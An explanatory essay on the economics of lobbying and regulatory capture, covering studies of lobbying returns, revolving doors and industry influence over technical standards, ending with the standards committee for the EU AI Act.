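A few researchers have directly estimated what companies gain from lobbying. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, studied a tax holiday that the US Congress passed in 2004. For a limited period, companies could bring home foreign profits and pay about 5.25% tax on them instead of 35%. The researchers compared the lobbying reports of 93 firms with the tax savings in their financial statements. The firms had spent about $283 million on lobbying and saved about $62.5 billion in tax, or more than $220 for each dollar spent.

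That is an upper limit on what lobbying achieved, because it credits lobbying with the whole saving. Congress might have passed the law anyway, and companies that had not lobbied could use the holiday too. Many firms would also have left their profits abroad rather than pay the 35% rate, so they would never have paid the tax they were said to have saved. The study also examined a successful campaign, while Posner expected most of the waste to come from failed ones. If lobbying had raised the chance of the law passing by one percentage point, that increase would have had an expected value of $625 million, or about $2.20 for each dollar spent on lobbying.

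Karam Kang (2016) dealt with some of these problems in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. She collected data on the energy industry's lobbying and on all federal energy legislation before Congress in 2007 and 2008, including bills that failed. She estimated a model in which firms on either side spend money to change the chance that a policy becomes law. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on that chance, yet its average return was over 130%. A small effect can pay well when the stakes are high. If spending €1 million raises the chance of a €1 billion benefit by 0.23 percentage points, it brings in €2.3 million on average. Kang's result depends on her model of how firms decide, but it is much more believable than a return of 22,000%.

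A high average return does not mean that firms should lobby more. In the contest between a strong and a weak firm, the strong one spent 16 and expected to win 80, a return of 5 euros for each euro spent, but its next euro would have brought in no more than it cost. To show that companies spend too little, a study would have to measure the return on an additional dollar of lobbying.

### Waste, transfers and useful information

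The contest model treats all spending as lost, but a bribe only transfers wealth. Krueger and Posner both noticed, however, that bribery may move the contest to government jobs, because more people will compete for them if officials can expect bribes. In Krueger's account, they may stay in education longer or remain unemployed while they wait for a post, and this time is a real loss. The loss is smaller when a few officials already hold the jobs and nobody expected the bribes.

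Posner recommended auctions for the same reason. When several companies want a television licence, a hearing on which of them would serve the public best gives them reason to spend money on lawyers and witnesses. In an auction, the winner's money goes to the government, which can spend it on something else. Companies might still try to rig the auction, so he thought the law should punish rigging severely. If Dublin had auctioned new taxi licences, the public would have received part of the money that went to existing holders. But passengers would still have had to wait for taxis if the city had sold too few licences.

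Posner also pointed out that some unions limited waste by choosing members for traits that applicants could not acquire, such as being white or the son of a member. Applicants had no reason to spend anything trying to improve their chances. We can therefore learn little about whether a rule is fair from how much waste it causes.

Spending may also produce something that other people value. When airlines could not cut fares, they offered better service, which passengers valued, though at less than it cost. The race for a patent monopoly can lead to useful inventions. Lobbyists can provide information about what a proposed law would do. Suppose a firm spends €4,000 on persuading a council, including a study that reveals a fault in a planned safety rule. If correcting the fault saves the town €5,000, the saving exceeds the cost of the lobbying, even though the firm commissioned the study for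 its own benefit.

The value of the information firms give officials depends on whether anyone can check it. A firm has little reason to publish a study that harms its case. Where a rival with opposite interests can pay for its own research, officials may learn a good deal from both. If the only other people affected are customers with €20 each at stake, officials will hear mainly from the firm and may come to depend on it for what they know about the industry.

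## Regulatory capture: definitions, causes and evidence

Legislatures leave much of the detail of regulation to agencies, which license firms, set prices and inspect factories. An agency deals with the same few companies every week and seldom hears from their customers. When it starts to serve the companies instead of the public, people say the industry has captured it. Commentators have blamed capture for oil spills, mine explosions and the financial crisis of 2007–09. In Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a reviewer of the academic work calls it a "rather undisciplined political idea", and scholars define it in quite different ways.

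### What counts as capture

The modern debate dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He saw this as how regulation normally works, and wrote that criticising the US railway regulator for favouring railways makes as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. The article is now closely identified with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

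Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a broad meaning of capture from a narrow one. In the broad sense, capture is any influence special interests have on what a state does, including its taxes and foreign policy. In the narrow sense, it occurs when a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that oversees it. The Dublin taxi cap of 1978 was capture only in the broad sense, because a minister imposed it and there were many licence holders.

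Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, sought a definition under which a charge of capture could fail. They apply the word only where policy consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and where the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore describe the public interest precisely enough that others could show the description to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry pursued the shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Engstrom (2013) likewise stresses that a charge of capture depends on what policy would otherwise have been, which is difficult to establish.

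The Dublin case meets this test fairly well, because the cap plainly harmed passengers and followed the licence holders' blockades. The hardest part to prove is that the government would have left entry open without the blockades.

### What an industry asks for

Stigler listed four favours that a state can grant an industry: paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, suppressing substitutes or promoting complementary products, and enforcing prices. US airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, whether or not they carried mail. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, a substitute, and airlines supported federal spending on airports, which complement air travel.

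Stigler thought that industries usually had good reason to want control over entry more than cash from the government. Quotas on imported oil were costing American consumers $5 billion a year or more, and he supposed that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. But anyone who opened a refinery could have claimed a share of the cash. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

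Industries do not get everything a cartel would choose, because politicians also listen to small firms. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Outsiders such as small towns also take part, either to seek a television channel or to oppose the loss of an unprofitable railway line.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing freight to trucks, mostly on short journeys, while farmers owned nearly a million trucks. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks all three predictions held, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation among 48 states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted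 for about a quarter, and the link with road quality could easily have been due to chance.

These results suggest that organised interests mattered, but a legislature that cared only about protecting its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. Signs of railway pressure were clearer in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

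His test on occupational licensing was less successful. He expected states to license an occupation sooner if it was large and concentrated in cities, but only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. Licensed professions had higher incomes than unlicensed ones in 1960, about $8,700 compared with $5,800. He took this as support for the idea that well-paid groups have more political power, assuming that they had also earned more before licensing. But licensing would itself have raised their incomes by keeping out competitors.

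### A regulator who needs both sides

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, explained in 1976 why regulators usually don't let an industry charge the full monopoly price, even if the industry has acquired its own regulation. In his model, the regulator wants political support, which rises with the industry's profit and falls as consumers pay more.

Suppose a product costs €20 to make and consumers buy 100 − p units at a price of p. Competition would bring the price down to €20, while a monopolist would charge €60 and earn €1,600. Cutting the monopoly price to €58 costs the industry only €4 and benefits consumers by €82, so a regulator who values consumers' support at all will cut the price somewhat. Raising the competitive price to €22 gives the industry €156 and costs consumers €158. A regulator who gets only slightly more support from a euro of profit than from a euro of benefit to consumers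 will allow that rise.

The table shows the price such a regulator would choose. Consumers' gain is the most they would have paid for what they bought, minus what they did pay.

| Support from €1 of profit, compared with €1 for consumers | Price | Industry's profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | €20 | €0 | €3,200 |
| 1.5 times | €40 | €1,200 | €1,800 |
| Twice | €46.67 | €1,422 | €1,422 |
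| Five times | €55.56 | €1,580 | €988 |
| Only profit counts | €60 | €1,600 | €800 |

In the model, the regulated price always lies between the competitive and monopoly levels, so an industry can have a great deal of influence without getting everything it wants. The model also implies which industries will attract regulation. Firms in a competitive industry want it because it can raise the price, and a monopoly's customers want it because it can lower the price. If the unregulated price would already be somewhere in between, both sides have less to gain.

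### An agency that hides what it knows

In Peltzman's model, the regulator knows the industry's costs. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, journal version 1991) models an agency that knows more than the legislature that depends on it. The firm knows whether its technology is good or poor, and the agency sometimes finds out. The legislature sees only the firm's final costs and the agency's report. The agency can hide what it has found but cannot forge evidence.

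Suppose a project costs €100 million with poor technology and €96 million with good technology, and the firm's managers can reduce either figure by working harder. They would want €5 million for the effort of saving €10 million, but only €1.8 million for the effort of saving €6 million. If Congress thinks the technology is poor, it asks for a final cost of €90 million and adds €5 million for the managers' effort. A firm with good technology can reach €90 million by saving only €6 million, and it keeps the difference of €3.2 million. If the agency proves that the technology is good, Congress can demand a lower cost and the firm loses that gain.

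The firm would therefore spend up to €3.2 million to keep the agency quiet. Favours to officials usually cost more than they are worth to the recipient, partly because both sides risk punishment. If it costs the firm €1.25 to give the agency €1 of benefit, the agency can receive at most €2.56 million of benefit. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it at least that much for evidence of good technology.

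Congress can reduce this reward by making secrecy less valuable. Suppose that when there is no evidence, it asks the firm to save only €5 million and pays €1.25 million for the effort. A firm with good technology then gains only €1.2 million by hiding that fact, and a reward of €0.96 million is enough. But a firm with poor technology now completes the project for €96.25 million, including effort, instead of €95 million.

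Nobody takes a bribe in the solution to this model, but the threat of capture is still costly, because Congress has to pay rewards to keep the agency honest and accept weaker incentives to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole compared actual collusion to the tip of an iceberg, with the rules that prevent it as the larger, hidden part.

They also considered nearby residents harmed by the firm's pollution. When Congress lacks evidence about the firm's technology, it allows a high-cost firm less output, so these residents may also want the agency to hide what it knows. To weaken that motive, Congress raises the output it allows without evidence, which makes secrecy more profitable for a firm with good technology. Giving these residents more power therefore increases the firm's profit, even if they never cooperate with the firm. This differs from Becker's model, in which opposing pressures restrain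 each other. The result depends on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down. The whole model also assumes that Congress serves the general good, which Laffont and Tirole acknowledged was an oversimplification.

### Careers, information and outlook

Industries have several ways of influencing a regulator. Laffont and Tirole thought outright bribes were uncommon, and gave more weight to jobs after government service, personal friendships and campaign money for the politicians who oversee an agency. An industry can also refrain from publicly criticising an agency that treats it well. Carpenter and Moss add that a regulator who wants to serve the public may back down if firms threaten lawsuits or political retaliation.

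Firms may influence regulators more effectively with the prospect of a job than with a bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that because everyone can see a firm hire its former regulators, officials still in office learn that it rewards leniency, whereas a secret payment gives them no such assurance. De Chiara and Schwarz find that letting officials take industry jobs depending on what they reported while in office is usually more efficient than banning such jobs.

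An industry can influence officials who want nothing from it if they depend on it for information. Suppose a rule requiring a factory filter would cost €30 million and prevent €40 million of harm, but the manufacturers tell the agency it would cost €50 million. If the agency cannot afford its own estimate, it will reject a worthwhile rule in good faith. Committees that write technical standards may face a similar problem, and so may agencies that oversee AI companies if they have to rely on the companies' own tests.

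Regulators may also come to see an industry's problems as its managers do. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision and would take the railways' view more readily as it got older. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of early capture. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission did.

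The law professor James Kwak calls this influence cultural capture. It is hard to prove, because officials may be unaware of it and their views can change for many other reasons. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, officials' friendly outlook toward firms counts as capture only if it harms the public and the firms set out to create it.

### Lobbyists who lose their senator

Researchers have learned most about the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry, because careers are better recorded than opinions. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, their revenue fell by 24%, immediately and for a long time, and it fell further if the senator had been more senior. Such a drop would be unlikely if clients paid these lobbyists only for their knowledge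 of policy. An earlier column by the same economists, *"Revolving Door" Lobbyists* (2010), estimated the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year.

According to the working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), the fall did not continue an earlier trend, and it also appeared in a small group of senators who left unexpectedly. This makes it less likely that the fall happened because senators who expected to lose an election had already lost influence.

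The study shows that clients pay for access, but not what the access gets them, since it measures lobbyists' revenue and not changes in the law. Lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue after the senator left, so they evidently also sold other things, including expertise and perhaps other contacts.

Official records also miss some former officials. US law requires people to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least 20% of their working time lobbying. Rocco d'Este and co-authors studied people who joined lobbying firms without registering. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10–20% when these people arrived, about as much as when a typical registered lobbyist joined. That is difficult to explain if they spent less than 20% of their time lobbying.

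### Patent examiners and their next employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) comes closer to measuring decisions by linking more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Most of these were law firms that write applications for inventors and can pay much more than the government. The patent office sends each application to a specialised unit, which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random, so examiners cannot easily pick the strong applications from firms they like.

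Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted 6.2–11% more to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, presumably because an examiner who wants to work in a particular city does not yet know which firms there will be hiring. The patents they granted to future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

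An examiner might instead favour a firm because they already shared its views, and then join it for the same reason. Three findings make this less likely to be the full explanation. Leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left for industry also favoured firms near their old university, whose location often predicted where they would work next, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not favour firms near theirs.

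By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Tabakovic and Wollmann's study gives stronger evidence of the shift in policy than of the industry's role in it. Law firms may not have asked for anything, because an examiner can guess what will please a future employer, and Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that they found no proof of explicit agreements. The harm to patent quality is the same either way, so the requirement of intent may be too strict for revolving doors.

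Tabakovic and Wollmann's result may not hold for other agencies. They note that earlier studies of American bank examiners tended not to find capture, and that law firms defending companies against the US securities regulator hired its harsher prosecutors. A firm may want a tough official because toughness shows skill. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that banning patent examiners from moving to industry could discourage talented people from taking the job, and they add that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

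### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some rules have both sincere and self-interested supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed a day without legal competition. Even if the two groups never met, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to offer.

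American air pollution rules followed the same pattern in the late 1970s. The government required new coal-fired power stations to remove a set share of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while miners of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted the rule because it gave power stations less reason to switch to low-sulphur western coal.

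In such cases, the details of a rule may reveal more than its existence. Suppose that cleaner air is worth €150 million, and that power stations could achieve it for €60 million by switching to cleaner coal or for €100 million by cleaning their smoke. If the coal lobby secures a rule that requires smoke cleaning, the public gains €50 million instead of €90 million. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than without any rule. If smoke cleaning cost €170 million, the rule would leave the public €20 million worse off, and they would call it strong capture. Miners' support for the rule would not be enough to show which kind of capture had occurred.

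Rules can also help large firms without any lobbying from them. A safety procedure that costs every bank €1 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a bank with €1 billion in revenue, but 5% at a bank with €20 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of Peltzman's examples: established companies can afford the tests that US law requires for new drugs far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the industry. Both sets of rules may still benefit the public on balance.

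Firms may also come to defend a rule they never asked for. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile companies stopped pressing for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and suggested that the cost of complying now kept out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss find this plausible but unproven, because laws also last when the public likes them or legislatures find them hard to change.

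### When the industry loses

Congress opened American airlines to competition in 1978 and removed much of the regulation of trucking in 1980. Most large airlines opposed the first change, and the main trucking association and the truck drivers' union opposed the second. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had kept new trunk airlines out of the market for decades, later closed.

This opposition supports Stigler's view of regulation. Firms that gain nothing from a rule seldom fight to keep it, and trucking regulation had restricted entry. Stigler reported that the number of carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew immensely. He also reported that firms were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new trucking certificates in the 1960s.

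The outcome counts against the claim that organised producers always win. One explanation is that the airlines had little profit left to defend, because of the costly competition on service that Posner described. This explains trucking less well, because existing firms still held valuable operating rights, which lost most of their value. Critics also influenced the outcome by making the issue public. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official said that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the people they regulated.

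Carpenter and Moss regard the CAB as the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard, but they think proof of the industry's part in shaping the agency's policy remains elusive. High fares and a closed market show that the airlines benefited from the policy, but researchers would also need to show how the airlines brought it about.

### Claims that nothing could refute

Stigler thought that researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, since its announced goals might be misleading. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for organised winners will almost certainly find some. A law that requires smoke alarms enriches the companies that make them, even if those companies never lobbied for it.

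Capture is even harder to test for if weak regulation can also count as capture. Carpenter and Moss argue that it can, and call the weakening of rules under industry pressure corrosive capture. They think it has been more common in recent decades than capture that creates barriers to entry, and cite federal regulators who ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. But if strict rules are evidence of capture by large firms and lax rules are evidence of capture by the whole industry, no policy could be evidence against the theory. A critic can avoid this by saying in advance what an uncaptured agency would have done.

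Economists have sometimes moved quickly from finding that an industry benefits from its regulation to concluding that governments should abolish that regulation. A ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article uses the article's most famous line as its first example of overclaiming. In the conclusion to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the more extreme diagnoses. The book's studies, mostly of American agencies, found limits to industry influence, which would often make it better to repair an agency than to close it.

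They acknowledge that their test may miss real cases, because firms seldom document their efforts to turn regulators against the public interest. An agency that relies on an industry's figures, and whose staff hope for jobs there, may favour that industry for years without leaving the evidence the test requires.

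## Industry control of technical standards

Governments leave many technical details to private committees run by standards bodies. These committees write specifications that markets or laws then rely on, for things such as the thread of a screw or the point at which a boiler must shut off its fuel. Companies that sell the products send employees to sit on the committees. A company that wants to influence an agency has to persuade officials, but on a standards committee its own staff can write the text.

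### Who writes a standard and who pays

Yates and Murphy trace the usual procedure for setting standards to engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century. A technical committee works towards consensus on a draft, and firms then choose whether to adopt the result. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies in the United States, defines consensus as agreement by more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity, after an effort to resolve every objection.

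| Body | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Delegates of national standards bodies | One vote per country. A draft needs two thirds of the votes of countries active in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| IEEE, an engineers' association responsible for Wi-Fi | Individuals or companies, depending on the project | At least 75% of votes in favour |
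| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Anyone, as an individual | The chair judges whether there is "rough consensus", and a steering group reviews the decision |
| CEN and CENELEC, the main European bodies | Experts and delegates from 34 national bodies | Public comment, then a vote in which large countries count for more |

Participants or their employers pay most of the cost of setting technical standards. In Europe, a company pays a fee to join its national standards body and asks for a seat in the national delegation, and experts usually pay for their own travel. Many bodies also earn money by selling the finished standards. A manufacturer can justify sending an engineer to meetings for years if the standard determines whether its product may be sold, but a customer with €20 at stake cannot justify taking part. The customer would also have to learn the subject and the procedure first.

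### How a voluntary document gains legal force

Some standards bind firms without any law. A company that ignores the Wi-Fi standard will make chips that can't connect to Wi-Fi networks. Legislatures give standards legal force in two main ways. They can copy or cite a standard in a statute, so that breaking the standard breaks the law, or they can presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the law.

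The European Union has used the second method since 1985. Its product laws set out "essential requirements" and leave the detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests from the standards bodies. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. Other routes remain legal, but if following the standard costs a firm €200,000 and proving compliance another way costs €500,000, nearly every firm will follow the standard. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in free access to them.

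### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by 1982, when the US Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. A small rival, Hydrolevel, sold one with a time delay, and in 1971 won an important customer, a gas company in Brooklyn.

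A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned a letter asking ASME about time delays. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the chairman, who could draft a reply without consulting the other members. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, suggested that a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to convince customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

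The court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The majority reasoned that the threat of damages would give ASME a reason to supervise its committees. The scheme had needed only two people in the right posts, and they did not have to change the code or win a vote.

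### Two hundred and thirty new members

Indian Head, the plaintiff in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, made plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law, and the code did not approve plastic conduit for the uses Indian Head wanted. One of the association's expert panels accepted a proposal to add it, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

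Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting, and together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied Tube alone found 155, including employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The group spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, or about $435 a vote. Group leaders directed the new members with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If none of the 230 had voted, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164.

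Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but had not broken them. In court, Allied Tube argued that its campaign was political lobbying, since governments routinely turned the code into law, and American antitrust law generally protects lobbying even when its purpose is to harm a competitor. The justices rejected this defence by seven votes to two, because the people who set the code had economic interests of their own and the public had not elected them or given them official authority. The court left firms free to argue their case through procedures that keep biased members from controlling the result.

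The case also meets the strict test for capture better than most, because the steel firms' intention and its effect on the vote are both on record. But few disputes over standards reach a court, and most leave no such record.

### A format with one possible winner

Whoever sets a committee's scope can decide much of the outcome before members discuss anything. Microsoft took Office Open XML (OOXML), its file format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, to Ecma, an industry standards body. In 2006 ISO approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported, and some governments were considering whether to use only open standards for their documents. The charter of Ecma's committee set the goal of a standard fully compatible with the formats Microsoft submitted, so the committee could not merge OOXML with OpenDocument or design something simpler.

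Ecma approved the format in December 2006 and sent it to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) through a fast-track procedure meant for finished standards. National bodies had five months to study and vote on more than 6,000 pages.

| Ballot | Active members in favour | All votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for approval | At least 67% | At most 25% |
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) |
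| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

Each country voted separately, and a few companies could swing its vote. In Sweden more than twenty firms, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted in favour. The Swedish standards body annulled the result because one company had voted more than once. Sweden then abstained. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and said it had withdrawn the offer.

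Between the two ballots, delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider about a thousand proposed changes and settled most of them in one batch without discussion. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the approval, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals and published the standard in November 2008.

Some countries may have switched their votes because the revisions met their objections, and IBM lobbied hard against Microsoft, so the result does not prove that Microsoft bought the vote. The two sides were competing pressure groups of the kind Becker describes, and both were well funded. Even so, the procedure left delegates little time to judge the document on its merits.

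### Hidden patents

A company can also profit by keeping quiet about its patents. Suppose a committee can choose between two equally good designs, one of which costs €1 more per device. A firm with a patent on the cheaper design could charge at most €1 per device if it announced the patent before the decision. If it waits until manufacturers have built factories around the standard, changing to the other design might cost them €30 per device, and the firm can charge almost that much.

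In the 1990s a Dell employee on a committee for computer components certified that the proposed standard did not infringe Dell's patents. After manufacturers had sold over a million computers that used it, Dell demanded royalties. Dell agreed not to enforce the patent after the FTC took action. In a later case the FTC accused Rambus, a chip designer, of concealing patents from a committee on computer memory. An appeals court overturned the FTC's ruling in 2008, partly because the FTC had not shown that the committee would have chosen a different design if it had known about the patents. Many standards bodies now ask participants to disclose relevant patents and license them on reasonable terms.

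### What commercial interests do to a committee's pace

A consensus rule gives every determined participant some power to delay. A firm may delay because its own design is not ready, or because it hopes rivals will give in first. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) measured delays at the IETF. Private-sector staff rose from about half of the IETF's participants in 1993 to over 80% in 2001, while agreeing on a standard took longer.

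The slowdown could have had other causes, such as harder technical problems or overworked reviewers. To separate these from commercial conflict, Simcoe compared the IETF's standards with the documents it publishes only as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same committees and reviews, so a slow chairman would delay both, but only the standards are worth a commercial fight. For each committee, Simcoe calculated the share of email addresses on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net, and tested whether standards slowed more than the other documents as this share rose.

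Simcoe estimated that each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time taken to make a standard. The typical share rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about 234 days, or nearly eight months, in a process that took 774 days on average. When he compared only documents from the same committee, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point. When he allowed for the possibility that authors moved controversial proposals out of the standards track, it rose to 12.3. The 30-point rise therefore implies a delay of roughly five months to a year.

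The effect was largest for software applications and data transport, where firms had products to protect, and close to zero in some other areas. Having an author from a university or non-profit organisation was associated with about five months more delay for standards than for ordinary documents. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to bargain with because they cannot trade patent licences or support a rival on another committee.

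Simcoe's study measures delay, so it cannot show whether the resulting standards were worse or favoured the companies involved. In his model, some delay is useful because designs improve while members argue. Delay becomes excessive only when members favour different proposals and cannot easily compensate the losers. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, find that a neutral person with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both waiting for agreement and choosing at random, even without knowing which proposal is better.

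### The committee behind the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to manage workers or judge credit. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data and allow human oversight. The Act requires judgements that are not purely technical, but leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards. For example, it says the risk remaining after precautions must be "acceptable", without fixing a level. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes such judgements as "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

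In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI. The work went to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), set up in 2021. The committee does not publish its membership, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they were members, or whose colleagues said so, and found 143.

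| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

These numbers are stronger evidence that business had a majority than that large American technology companies dominated. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members, about 13 people, worked for US firms, and civil society had the same number of members. More than half of the corporate members represented European companies.

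The case against the largest firms depends mainly on interviews, several of them anonymous. A multinational with offices in many countries can join many national delegations. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries give similar opinions before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. A national officer estimated that about twenty people on a national committee follow the work and at most five write the text, so a headcount may greatly understate the influence of firms that can pay for full-time staff. But heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, and those committees include other members.

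### What the standards bodies and the Commission replied

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that most participants came from industry and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It counted more than 200 registered experts and said that civil society participated much more than in other product rules.

A year later, however, the European Commission told the Ombudsman in a reply that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a March 2025 questionnaire. The two counts may differ because they covered different people, or because the questionnaire classed some consultants as independents. Outsiders cannot check because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission itself sees only which national body appointed each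 expert, not who employs them.

CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that a website and newsletter on the AI work go beyond their usual practice. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

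### A dispute over the word "risk"

In one dispute on JTC 21, some members wanted to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management that the AI Act requires. According to one participant, these members came mainly from large American firms. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at ISO and was also the editor for the European project.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the EU AI Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects qualified applicants, who lose €5 million as a result. Fixing the program would cost the company €2 million, and the company expects to lose only €500,000 from lawsuits and damage to its reputation if it does nothing. A manager who considers only the company's risk would leave the program alone, but the Act's definition of risk includes the applicants'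 losses.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of this work by over a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large firms wanted the delay, but Simcoe's results suggest that a committee whose members want different outcomes can lose that much time without anyone planning to obstruct it. The Commission also ruled the international standard unsuitable, so the firms that wanted it did not get it.

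The standards supporting the EU's AI Act were due in 2025. In April that year the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, warned readers to expect delays. By late 2025 the Commission was calling the standards "long-overdue", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, and only the quality management draft had reached public enquiry. CEN adopted it in July 2026 as EN 18286, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk management standard was next. The EU meanwhile amended the Act, which will take full effect in 2028.

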